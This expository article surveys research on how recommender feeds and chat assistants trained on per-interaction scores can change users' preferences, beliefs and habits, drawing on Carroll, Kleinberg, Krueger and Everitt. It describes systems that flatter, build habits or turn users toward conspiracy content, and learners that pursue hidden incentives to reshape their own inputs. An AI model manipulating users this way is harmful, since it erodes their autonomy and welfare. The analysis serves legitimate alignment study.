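# How systems that optimize one interaction at a time change their users over time

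## Systems that are scored one interaction at a time

A recommender system is software that picks, from a very large collection of videos, posts, songs or products, the few that a person will see next. A chat assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that replies to whatever a person types. Companies improve both against a score that usually covers something short, such as one recommended video, one visit to an app or one reply, but people may use these products for years. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers typically train chat assistants to win approval in brief, isolated interactions, while people use them over long periods. The worry with both feeds and assistants is that thousands of interactions that each score well may together change what a person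 likes, believes and habitually does.

### How a feed ranks items

Most large feeds choose what to show in two stages. A fast, rough search narrows all the available items to a few hundred candidates, and a slower model ranks those. On Facebook Watch, Facebook's video service, the ranking model estimates how likely the user is to click on each candidate, comment on it or respond in some other way, and the system combines the estimates into one relevance score (*CAM2*, 2023).

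X, the social network formerly called Twitter, has published more of its recipe. According to X (2026), the model behind its "For You" feed takes in a user's history of likes, replies and shares and estimates, for each candidate post, the probability of fifteen actions, among them a like, a reply, a click, a long look, a follow, a block and a report. The score is a weighted sum:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + … + w(report) × P(report)

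Likes and shares add to a post's score, and blocks, mutes and reports subtract from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like is worth 1, a reply 5 and a block −100. A post with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a block scores 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.14. A more provocative post, with a 4% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a reply and a 0.05% chance of a block, scores 0.04 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.19 and ranks higher.

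This sum reflects the user's past actions, but the only part of the user's future it includes is the next action. Even a follow, which may shape the feed for months, counts as one action with one weight. A designer can use the weights to account for some later effects, for instance by making a follow worth fifty likes, but that weight is a guess about follows in general and isn't based on what later happens to the user.

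Video services rank videos by watch time as well as by clicks. A company post describes how YouTube's ranking changed. In 2008 the site ranked videos by overall popularity. By 2011 its engineers had noticed that people often clicked on a video and left when it was the wrong one. In 2012 they added watch time to the ranking signals, and views immediately fell 20%. The company has since asked viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime", and it trains a model to predict the ratings of the many viewers who don't answer.

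Ranking videos by watch time requires predicting how long a person will watch a video on a particular showing. The prediction doesn't cover anything after that viewing. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) describes the method that YouTube introduced, which trains an ordinary click predictor but weights each click by its watch time and each non-click by one. If k of N showings lead to a click, the odds that the predictor learns are the total watch time divided by (N − k), which equals the average watch time per showing divided by (1 − k/N). Only about one showing in a hundred leads to a click, so the divisor is close to 1 and the odds are very nearly the expected watch time. With 1,000 showings, ten clicks and 300 seconds of viewing after each click, the odds are 3,000/990, or about 3.03, compared with a true average of 3 seconds.

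### How a chat assistant learns from ratings

A newly trained language model only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant through reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rater reads a prompt and two candidate replies and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score replies so that the ones people prefer score higher. In the usual form, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the replies' scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives A about 88%. The developers then train the assistant to write replies that score high. Companies can also collect simple ratings, such as a thumbs-up, from users.

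Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that these comparisons are retrospective. The rater judges after reading the reply, so the judgement already reflects whether the reply reassured, flattered or impressed them, but not what happens later. The rater is often a contractor with no stake in the question, and if a user takes similar advice and regrets it a month later, the score does not change.

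### Episode, horizon and user state

An *episode* is the stretch of interaction over which a system's designers add up its score, such as one recommended item, one session, or one rated reply. A *myopic objective* is a training objective that counts only the current episode's reward. The *optimization horizon* is the number of steps over which training maximizes reward, counting the present one. If r₀ is the present reward and r₁, r₂, and so on are later rewards, a system with horizon H learns to maximize the expected value of r₀ + r₁ + … + r₍H−1₎. When H = 1, it learns to maximize only the expected value of r₀.

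Another way to write the same idea is to shrink each later reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the sum becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Should I send this notification?*, used this form at Twitter to decide when to send phone notifications. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the best policy is to send every notification, because each one sent has some chance of being opened. The harm comes later, when users learn to ignore notifications or turn them off.

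How myopic a system is depends on the length of the episode it is scored on. A feed optimized for total watch time over a session takes into account how each video affects the rest of that session, but not how it affects the following week. O'Brien and colleagues describe sessions as lasting minutes to hours. They wrote in 2022 that most recommender systems were myopic, but *Impatient Bandits* (2023) describes a shift towards measuring success over weeks or months, and mentions podcast recommendations optimized for listening over the following 60 days. Chat assistants are harder to classify. Carroll and colleagues consider standard training on human feedback close to a myopic objective, but also close to one that scores a whole conversation by the person's view at the end of it, and they warn that it is often hard to tell whether a system is truly myopic.

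*Engagement* means measured use, such as clicks, watch time, replies or return visits. Companies use the word differently. In a short guide to its recommendations, YouTube uses it for how long people watch, and puts clicks under "appeal" and survey answers under "satisfaction". *User state* means whatever in a person determines later behaviour, such as preferences, beliefs, habits and trust. Clickbait, for example, can change a person's state without changing their interests, by making them trust the next headline a little less.

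| | Video feed | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Episode | One recommended video, from its appearance on the screen until the person moves on | One reply, up to the moment of rating |
| Myopic objective | Expected watch time for this video | The rater's preference for this reply over another |
| A longer optimization horizon | The evening's session, or the next 60 days | The whole conversation, or the next month of conversations |
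| Engagement | Clicks, minutes watched, opening the app again tomorrow | Messages sent, length of the conversation, return visits |
| User state | Patience for long videos, trust in titles, the habit of opening the app in bed | Confidence in one's own judgement, beliefs about a quarrel, the habit of asking the assistant first |

### Change without a plan

A man who watches cycling videos after dinner might open his feed one evening to a heated argument about helmet laws, ranked first because it has the highest expected watch time. He watches all of it. The next evening, the ranking model makes a new forecast using his updated history, so it predicts longer watch times for other arguments, and he may also be slightly more willing to watch one. Over a year, this can change his tastes in ways that would not have happened without the feed, even if no part of the system represents how they are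 changing.

The same can happen with an assistant. A woman describes a dispute with her sister, and the assistant takes her side because raters have tended to like such replies. She leaves a little more confident that she is right. When she returns, she describes her sister less charitably, and the assistant bases its reply on that description.

These stories are invented, and only evidence can show whether anything like them happens to many people, but their structure is general. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) describe a loop in which a person's state after an interaction depends on their state before it and on the items the recommender showed, and the recommender's next choice depends on the history so far. The ordinary engagement score doesn't count the change in the person as good or bad. They observe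 that a system that completely replaced a user's preferences would still be "performing well" as long as the user stayed engaged. Training may merely overlook such a change or may actually reward the system for causing it, and the remedy depends on which.

### Four links in the harm claim

To get from this loop to the claim that such systems harm people takes four steps, and any of them can fail.

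1. *The objective selects a behaviour.* Training on the score, or tuning by it, makes the system do more of something, such as recommending arguments or taking the user's side. This fails if the behaviour earns no more than its alternatives, or if the company overrides the score. YouTube, for one, says that it demotes flat-earth videos even though some viewers report being very satisfied with them.
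2. *The behaviour changes users.* A man who watches arguments because arguments fill his screen may not have changed at all. If the feed went back to cycling, so would he. The claim needs a change in his state, one that would show up in what he chose from the same menu as before.
3. *The change accumulates.* Small effects can add up or wash out.
4. *Users are worse off, or would reject the change.* A lasting change in what somebody likes might be harmless, or welcome.

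The long-term effect of small shifts depends on how quickly they fade. Suppose each video shifts one of a person's tastes by 0.001, on a scale where the person's friends would easily notice a shift of 1. If nothing fades, a thousand videos produce a shift of 1. If half of the accumulated shift fades before each new video, the total never exceeds 0.002. An experiment that tests people immediately after one video would measure 0.001 in both cases.

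No single kind of evidence tests all four links, and strong evidence for one link does not make up for weak evidence for another. Formal models and simulations can show which behaviour an objective selects, given a description of how users respond. They mostly assume that this behaviour changes users, and how fast, so they cannot test whether it does. Field experiments, in which researchers alter the feeds of a randomly chosen group, do test whether a feed changes people, but they run for weeks or months and could miss changes that accumulate more slowly. Trials in which people talk to an assistant daily for a month can track a change as it grows or fades. However, the researchers often set the assistant's manner themselves, so the results are weak evidence about whether commercial training would have produced the same manner. Usage logs and incident reports come from deployed systems with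 real users, sometimes over long periods, but they usually lack a comparison group, and a person who talks to an assistant for hours a day may have been lonely beforehand.

### Which changes people would accept

Changes in users can be good. People learn things, acquire a taste for difficult music, or drop a prejudice, and a good recommendation or a patient answer can help with any of these. YouTube's post describes a boy who came to understand linear algebra through animated videos the site recommended. Carroll and colleagues note that influencing the user may be the main purpose of a tutoring program or a therapy chatbot. People also change without software. The question about a given change is therefore whether the person would accept it, and the answer depends on when they are asked.

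Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger, and the assistant can follow either her earlier instruction or her present one. In a second version, the assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries about her health leaves her more satisfied in the end than nagging her, so it soothes them. Alice ends up eating badly and is perfectly content. She approves when asked afterwards, though she might have been horrified if asked at the start.

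Always deferring to a person's earlier self would favor the earlier Alice, but it would also mean rejecting the change in a student who once thought mathematics pointless and came to value it. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who then approves of being shown conspiracy theories. They note that changing the story but keeping the mathematics can make the influence look desirable. Even a complete record of what a person approved of before and after may therefore not be enough to judge whether the change was acceptable, so some standard from outside the record is needed. One candidate is the *natural shift*, which is how the person's preferences would have changed without the system. This standard is also open to dispute, because people left alone do not always change for the better.

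## Why a per-interaction score leaves out later effects

Two functions describe the loop between a system and its user. If θₜ is the user state at interaction t and aₜ is the item or reply that the system chooses, they are:

reward now = r(θₜ, aₜ)

next state: θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, aₜ)

The function r gives the average watch time or rating that an action gets from a person in a given state. The function f gives that person's state when they come back.

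### The term that the myopic objective drops

A myopic system picks the action with the largest r(θₜ, a). A system with a longer horizon picks the actions that make the sum of such rewards as large as possible. To compare the two, let V(θ) be the most reward that the remaining interactions can yield from a person who starts them in state θ. At each step, the long-horizon system then picks the action that maximizes

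r(θₜ, a) + V(f(θₜ, a))

and the myopic system does the same without V. Since f appears only inside V, dropping V removes every effect of the action on the person. This does no damage if all the available actions leave the person in equally rewarding states, because V then adds the same amount to each option. A myopic objective therefore suits people whom the system cannot change.

In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the party whose decision causes it, as when a factory's waste kills a fishery downstream. Similarly, a per-interaction score counts today's click but leaves out the loss of trust that lowers next month's score. The company could include that loss by adding up rewards over a longer period. This would restore V but still leave out the user's welfare, because r does not measure the user's own gain or loss.

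For a chat assistant, r is the rater's preference and f covers the reply's later effects on the user. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) lists declining cognitive skills, weaker social ties and a loss of agency among the effects that reward models may miss. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes a similar case for feeds, in which short, fast clips chosen for immediate enjoyment shorten people's attention spans. Both papers describe possible effects without measuring them.

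The dropped term can be very large. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) studies a simple change of state, in which a user leaves after an item they dislike. In its example, half of the users like category A with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.1, while everyone likes category B with probability of about 0.8. The system cannot tell the two groups apart at the start. The myopic choice is B, because 0.8 beats A's average of 0.525. But a user who likes each item with probability p enjoys an average of p/(1 − p) items before leaving, which is 19 items at 0.95, about 4 at 0.8 and only 0.11 at 0.1. Always recommending A therefore yields 9.55 liked items per user, compared with about 4 for always recommending B. The paper also proves that, for any factor, there is some case in which the best policy beats the myopic one by at least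 that factor. In this example, though, the higher total comes from serving half the users very well and driving the other half away almost at once.

### Three ten-session examples

The following numbers are invented to show how the objectives differ. In each case, a system chooses one item per session for ten sessions. A solid item scores 4 every time unless something changes the user.

| The other item on offer | Myopic system | Solid items throughout | Other item throughout |
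|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait: earns 5 once, after which trust falls for good, so that clickbait earns 2 and solid items 1 | 5 + 9 × 2 = 23 | 40 | 23 |
| Habit-forming item: earns 5, and one more each time it appears | 5 + 6 + … + 14 = 95 | 40 | 95 |
| The same item with a slower start: earns 3, and one more each time | 40 | 40 | 3 + 4 + … + 12 = 75 |

The myopic system picks clickbait from the first session onward, because clickbait outscores solid items 5 to 4 at the start and 2 to 1 afterwards. An engineer who compared the two on any single day would find clickbait ahead. Only a comparison with users who never saw clickbait would reveal the loss.

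A system can avoid this by looking just one session further ahead, since a solid item followed by clickbait earns 9 and two rounds of clickbait earn 7. The best ten-session plan earns 41 because it saves clickbait for the final session, when the score includes no later sessions that the lost trust could affect. Carroll and colleagues found the same last-session effect in their own clickbait example. A system that makes a new plan before every session always has a later session to consider, so it keeps choosing solid items.

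The horizon makes no difference for the habit-forming item that starts at 5, because it scores higher both now and later. Suppose the user loses half an hour of sleep they would rather have had each time the item is shown. The totals would still be 95 and 40, even if the user lost half the night. The lost sleep affects r only if tiredness eventually makes the user watch less.

If the same item starts at 3, the myopic system chooses the alternative instead, which earns 4 each session. The two tie at 12 over three sessions, and the item wins by 18 to 16 over four, so any system that optimizes over at least four sessions will choose the item. Myopia protects the user here, but only until something else starts the habit. If an editor's pick and a friend's link each show the person the item once, a third showing would earn 5, and the myopic system would choose it from then on.

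### When the reward function itself changes

In these examples the user's state changes how much reward an item yields, and everyone agrees on what the rewards are. Carroll and colleagues study people whose idea of a good outcome changes. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Their version, a *dynamic reward* process, has a reward function for each "cognitive state" (roughly, user state) that the person might be in. An action can move the person from one cognitive state to another, and the reward functions for the two states may score the same event in opposite ways.

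Bob is a user whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Before the system influences him, he scores seeing a conspiracy video at −100 and not seeing it at 10. Afterward, he scores seeing it at 100 and not seeing it at −100. No policy is best by both sets of scores, so Carroll and colleagues call the case *normatively ambiguous*.

A recommender that uses reinforcement learning to maximize long-run clicks in effect scores each moment by the person's reward function at that moment, because the clicks come from the person as they are then. Showing Bob conspiracy videos earns −100 in the first step and 100 in each later step, for totals of −100, 0 and 100 over one, two and three steps. Leaving him alone earns totals of 10, 20 and 30. With a horizon of one or two steps, the system leaves him alone. With any longer horizon, it turns him into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one.

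Carroll and colleagues argue that using this objective to judge whether Bob is better off assumes that a point awarded by the natural Bob and a point awarded by the influenced Bob measure the same thing. They construct a case in which that assumption produces a result nobody wants. A person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in their ordinary state, and at 25 and 20 in the influenced state. The person prefers inaction in both states. But they score both actions higher when influenced, so over ten steps constant inaction earns 50, while influencing them in every step but the last earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185.

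### How the horizon affects influence

Carroll and colleagues say a system influences a person if it moves the person's reward functions away from how they would naturally shift. An objective creates an *incentive* for influence if every policy that maximizes it influences the person. They then identify three ways the optimization horizon matters.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes twenty steps to change somebody's mind about a subject, a system trained on ten-step episodes cannot make that change during training. This is true of both gradual teaching and gradual manipulation.

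A longer horizon also gives influence time to offset an initial loss in score. Bob's first conspiracy video scores 110 points lower than leaving him alone, and only later videos make up the difference.

The remaining effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon can reveal costs that a short one hides. Clickbait, for example, lowers users' trust and therefore later rewards, so a system that counts those rewards has an incentive to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

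Earlier researchers disagreed about whether systems should stay myopic or look further ahead, and these three effects explain how both sides could have had good examples. The effects can also combine. In one case constructed by Carroll and colleagues, doing nothing earns 1 per step, while influence loses 10 in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on into negative numbers. Influence is the better choice only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so lengthening the horizon from 5 steps to 10 would introduce it, and going on to 20 would remove it. Carroll and colleagues also build a contrived case in which influence is best at every odd horizon and at no even one.

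### What the theorem requires

Their Theorem 1 gives conditions under which a long enough horizon always makes influence the best choice. It assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the outcome of every action is certain. It also assumes that the person has exactly two possible reward functions, starts with the uninfluenced one, and switches to the other only through a particular influence action, which the system can reach. The switch is assumed to be permanent.

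Suppose that, in the very long run, some policy that influences the person earns a higher average reward per step than any policy that never influences them. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximizes the summed reward influences the person.

In the proof, reaching the influence action takes a certain number of steps and may sacrifice some reward, but that loss happens once, and the advantage afterwards accumulates. For example, if the change loses 20 points and raises the average from 4 to 4.5 per session, it breaks even after 40 sessions and gains from then on. Because the number of possible policies is finite, some horizon is long enough for the influencing policy to overtake every policy that never influences.

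The theorem does not give the length of that horizon, which could be longer than anyone uses the product. Its guarantee also doesn't hold for people who can change back. Because "higher reward" means only more of whatever the system counts, the theorem covers welcome changes as well as harmful ones.

### Why no horizon removes all harmful influence

A system that plans afresh before each session might have a catalogue of solid items plus the clickbait and the slow-starting habit-forming item from the examples above. With a horizon of one session, it shows clickbait. With two or three, it shows solid items. With four, it starts building the habit, because four showings of the habit-forming item earn 18, while the best alternative, three solid items followed by clickbait, earns 17. The designer can avoid both harms by choosing a horizon of two or three, but has to know these numbers to do so.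 If the catalogue also includes the habit-forming item that starts at 5, no horizon avoids harm, because the system chooses that item at every horizon.

The horizon determines which rewards the system adds up, not what those rewards measure. If a harmful change lowers later engagement, a horizon long enough to include the drop discourages it. If the change raises engagement, a longer horizon encourages it, and a short horizon does not prevent it when the increase is immediate. Flattery in a chat assistant is an example of an immediate increase. Carroll and colleagues point out that an assistant trained on single exchanges can still adapt its reply to a person's beliefs and mood to win approval. They also compare eight candidate objectives that specify which of a person's reward functions should count, and find problems with each.

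Carroll and colleagues illustrate why it is hard to tell whether a system is truly myopic with a recommender that picks one item at a time, always the one with the highest predicted watch time for the session. That prediction includes watch time from the videos that will follow. If the company repeatedly retrains the predictor on data from the system's latest version, each round can improve on the last, and with accurate enough predictions the system converges on the same behaviour as one that plans the whole session. Its effective horizon is then the longest period that the metric covers. Real platforms filter and re-rank their recommendations, and their users and catalogues keep changing, so nobody yet knows how closely they follow this pattern.

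### When more engagement means less value

The discussion so far treats engagement as a fair measure of what a person wants at the time and considers what happens later. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that engagement can be a poor measure even within one session, and even for a company that wants only to make its users happy. The paper gives the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away.

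In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user has an impulsive self, which reacts to the current item, and a reflective self, which looks ahead and whose preferences count as what the person really wants. After each item, the reflective self is still interested with probability q. While it is interested, each item gives it an average value v, and the same time spent elsewhere would be worth W. Whether or not the reflective self has had enough, the impulsive self is drawn into the next item with probability p, the *moreishness* of the content.

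A session then has two phases. The reflective self enjoys an average of 1/(1 − q) items, for a gain of v − W each. Impulse then carries the person through another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W because it gives the reflective self nothing. Therefore:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected value is negative, the reflective self keeps the person away, so the session length is zero. For example, we can set v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9 and increase only the moreishness.

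| Moreishness p | Expected items per session | Expected value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 (about 0.909) | 20 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0 (the person stays away) | 0 |

Sessions get longer as the user gets less from them, until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove in general that when the company can vary only p, the setting that maximizes session length leaves the user with a value of exactly zero. Better content can also produce sessions that average 20 items, as happens when p = 0 and q is raised to 0.95, but then the user gains 20. A company that records only session length cannot distinguish these cases.

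A moderate amount of moreishness can also leave the user better off, because content that grabs attention is often more enjoyable. In a version of the model where v = 2 + 0.4p, the user's value peaks at 11, when p is 0.5. Session length continues to grow until p reaches about 0.93, where sessions average nearly 24 items and the user again gets nothing. Engagement is therefore a good guide to the user's value only up to p = 0.5, and the company needs other evidence to know whether p has passed that point.

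All of this can happen without any change in the person. The model assumes that past use has no effect on later enjoyment, and Kleinberg and colleagues contrast this with formal models of addiction. Optimizing over a longer period would not help in this model, because every session is alike, so the setting that maximizes the length of one session also maximizes the total time over a year. If use also formed a habit, that problem would add to this one.

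How well the model fits depends on how often impulse and reflection conflict. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views over-represent fast, emotional reactions, especially where people make many choices quickly. *Position* (2026) similarly argues that when people ask assistants for help with relationships or hard decisions, the reply they want to hear is often not the one that would serve them best. In *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024), users choose by one set of values but want to be served by another, so their behaviour is an unreliable measure of how much they benefit.

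*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) considers what users can do about this. In its model, a user's reflective self decides whether to engage with a recommendation and their impulsive self decides for how long. Users can steer the algorithm by refusing items that would hold their attention, but they give up something now for better recommendations later, so this works only for people who look far enough ahead.

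## Changing users by accident and changing them for reward

An *incidental shift* is a change in users that a system causes but that doesn't raise its training reward. For example, a feed can change a person's taste as a by-product of accurately guessing what they like. An *incentivized shift* does raise that reward, so training favours causing it. We can tell them apart by recomputing the system's score as if the person had never changed. The shift is incentivized if the score falls, and incidental otherwise.

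The man who watches cycling videos after dinner clicks on 30% of cycling videos and 25% of gardening videos (these numbers are again invented). The feed is trained to get the current click, so it shows him a cycling video every evening. He loses interest in gardening, and after a month he would click on only 15% of those videos. His taste has narrowed, but the feed still gets 0.30 clicks per evening, the same as if he had kept his interest in gardening. The shift is incidental. Even if the repetition raised his click rate on cycling videos to 40%, the shift would still be incidental as long as training credits each recommendation only with its own click, because the earlier recommendations would get no credit for the extra clicks.

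Suppose instead that the score adds up clicks over ten evenings, and that the feed can also show heated arguments. He clicks on 25% of these at first. Each one he sees raises that chance by two percentage points and reduces his interest in everything else, which makes him easier to predict. Ten evenings of arguments get 0.25 + 0.27 + … + 0.43 = 3.4 expected clicks, compared with 3.0 for cycling. If his taste didn't change, the arguments would get only 2.5, so the shift in his taste is incentivized. After a month the two feeds would look much alike, since each shows him more and more of one thing. They differ on the first evening, when the ten-evening feed shows him an argument instead of the video he is more likely to click.

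A feed can also improve its accuracy by losing users. Suppose it guesses correctly 80% of the time for 100 users with strong views and 50% of the time for 100 moderates, an average of 65%. If its inflammatory posts drive the moderates away, its average rises to 80%, although nobody's taste has changed. Its correct guesses per round fall from 130 to 80, so scoring the feed on total correct guesses instead of accuracy would penalize it for driving moderates away.

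### Present, revealed and pursued

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies changes that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. A recommender, for example, can change who uses the service or what each user clicks on. Some systems are meant to cause such changes, as when a collision alarm makes collisions rarer.

Krueger and colleagues separate three questions about an incentive. It is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's measured performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it shows the behaviour. An incentive to drive moderates away is present whenever they are harder to predict and the score is an average. Training a learner only on its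 current prediction never links its choice to who comes back, so the incentive stays hidden. A learner may not pursue even a revealed incentive, perhaps because it is too hard to work out which posts drive people away.

Engineers already hide incentives in this way when they keep test questions out of the training data, so that a model cannot score perfectly by memorizing the answers. Krueger and colleagues warn that an engineer who does not realize that a training method is hiding an incentive may reveal it by switching methods, without changing how the model is scored.

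Hiding an incentive does not prevent the behaviour it would encourage. The one-click cycling feed narrows people's tastes even though it has no incentive to. Krueger and colleagues also distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the former, because they do not want a system to resist changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

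### Two tests of whether a learner stays myopic

Krueger and colleagues built two very small problems to find out when training reveals a hidden incentive. Each offers an intended way to do well and a second way that gives up some score now to make later steps easier. A learner fails if it adopts the second.

In the prediction test, the learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. If guesses didn't affect later numbers, the best guess for both would be 0. But if the learner guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number is certain to be 0 at the next step. A guess just above 0.5 raises the expected error on the second number from 1 to about 1.25, but removes the next step's expected error on the first number, which would otherwise equal that number's variance. If that variance is greater than 0.25, a learner that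 guesses this way at every step has a lower expected loss from the second step onward.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on both moves:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more immediately but lowers the reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0, so the agent's objective counts only the immediate reward. The agent passes the test by defecting, because cooperation means that later rewards have shaped its behaviour.

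Ordinary learners passed both tests because they adjusted their behaviour in small steps to improve the current score, and every step led towards guessing 0 or defecting.

Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which tunes learning systems automatically by training many learners side by side. After a set interval, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly varies settings such as the learning rate. The score and each learner's own training rule stayed the same, but large populations now often failed both tests. Failures were more common with larger populations (up to 1,000 learners in the dilemma) and with shorter intervals between rounds of copying.

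One reason is that the copying step compares learners after their earlier choices have taken effect. Guessing above 0.5 lowers a learner's score at every step, but by the time of the comparison it has also made the first number easy to predict. The learner can therefore outscore one that guesses 0.5 and be copied. To test this explanation, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a different outer method that maximized total reward over the interval. In the dilemma, this method produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step.

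Population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of a single step, so the length of the interval cannot fully explain it. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, which raises its present reward. In a worked example from Krueger and colleagues, five agents all cooperate and earn 0 until one switches to defecting. It earns 1/2 and is copied over a neighbour, but at the next step it earns −1/2, the lowest score in the group, and is overwritten.

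The same correlation can mislead a learner with no outer method. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, again with γ at 0. Steady cooperation averages about 0 and steady defection about −1/2, so the estimates can hide the fact that defecting always earns more at any given moment. The learner mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs when the researchers started it with a false memory of a bad defection and its previous move set to cooperation. Without this start, it always learned to defect.

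### Rotating the learners

Krueger and colleagues propose a fix they call *context swapping*. They run as many copies of the environment as there are learners and move every learner to a different copy at each step. A learner that cooperates then loses 1/2 in reward, and the learner that takes over its copy gains 1. Selection therefore favours the second learner over the one that cooperated.

Swapping cut failures to near the level of ordinary learners in both tests, and Q-learning passed every time. The exception was a small population of ten learners with copying after every step, where agents still cooperated as much as 20% of the time.

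### The simulated news feed

The third experiment replaces the puzzles with a crude model of news recommendation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step the simulation draws a user, with loyal types more likely to appear. A small neural network, trained to predict which article the user will click on, chooses the top article. The user then clicks according to their interests. That user type's loyalty changes in proportion to its interest in the top article, and its interest in that kind of article always grows.

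The last rule builds shifts into the experiment, so it can test whether selection among recommenders makes them faster or larger, but not whether real readers respond this way. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials, each with 20 recommenders. In one condition, population-based training replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate every ten steps. Recommenders in this condition became accurate sooner. The user base and users' interests both changed faster, and interests also changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up nearly the whole audience.

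Accuracy could explain part of this, since an accurate recommender shows people more of what they already like. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, those trained with selection caused larger shifts than those trained without it, but at low accuracy they caused smaller ones. Only fairly strong recommenders seem to have been able to exploit the incentive.

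Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift here. Krueger and colleagues believe it doesn't suit this environment. The copies begin with identical users who then develop differently, so the best recommendations in one copy may be poor in another. Interests also build up in the news simulation, so a recommender that returns to a copy can benefit from changes it made earlier. In the dilemma, a copy retains only the last move, so a learner's earlier choices have no effect by the time it returns. Swapping also cannot reduce the incidental part of the shift, because users' interest grows in whatever article appears, whichever recommender chose it.

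### A long horizon through the outer loop

An *outer loop* is a slower process that selects among trained systems or settings, such as population-based training or a product team comparing versions of a feed. A company may train every version on single clicks but still choose between them based on their results over months.

Suppose a team compares two per-click models that differ only in how heavily they weigh a person's most recent clicks, giving each model 100,000 users. After a month, 70.0% of the first model's users still open the app, compared with 70.4% of the second's. The team keeps the second model and tests new variants of it the following month. That model may have retained more people because its choices were better, which benefits everyone, or because reacting quickly to recent clicks builds a checking habit. The retention figures would be the same either way. If habit was the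 cause, the company has selected for it, although neither model was trained on anything beyond the next click. Over many rounds of testing, the feed could come to resemble one trained with a horizon of a month.

Such a test works like the unswapped version of the experiments above. Each person stays with one model for the whole month, so the model's score includes the effects of its earlier choices on that person. Reassigning people to a random model every day would work like context swapping, because both models would benefit about equally from any habit that one of them built. But it would also hide the damage done by clickbait, which appears only when a model keeps serving the users it has disappointed.

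It is uncertain how strongly product tests push in this direction. In tests by Krueger and colleagues, population-based training needed large populations and frequent copying to change behaviour, and a team that compares two versions a month applies much weaker selection. An outer loop can also only favour the kinds of shift that some version already causes. Automated tuning that tries hundreds of settings against a retention score would be closer to the experiments. To establish that its feed is myopic, a company therefore has to examine both the training objective and every measure it uses to decide which version to keep.

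### Incentives as paths in a diagram

The experiments detect an incentive by watching what learners do, while *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to look for one before training anything. The method uses a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special nodes mark the system's decision and its score. For a recommender, one arrow runs from the posts it shows to the user's clicks, and another path runs from the posts to the user's opinions and then to the clicks.

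A system has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if it can affect its score through that variable. More precisely, the incentive exists if, for every best policy, the expected score would change if the variable took the value it would have had under some different decision and everything else stayed the same. For example, suppose the best policy shows a political post, which angers the reader and has a 50% chance of a click. If the reader were instead as calm as an apolitical post would leave them, the same political post would have a 30% chance. The 20-point difference comes through the reader's mood, so the system has an instrumental control incentive over that mood.

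Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the score. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program that would benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, but has no incentive to control the resignation because it cannot bring it about.

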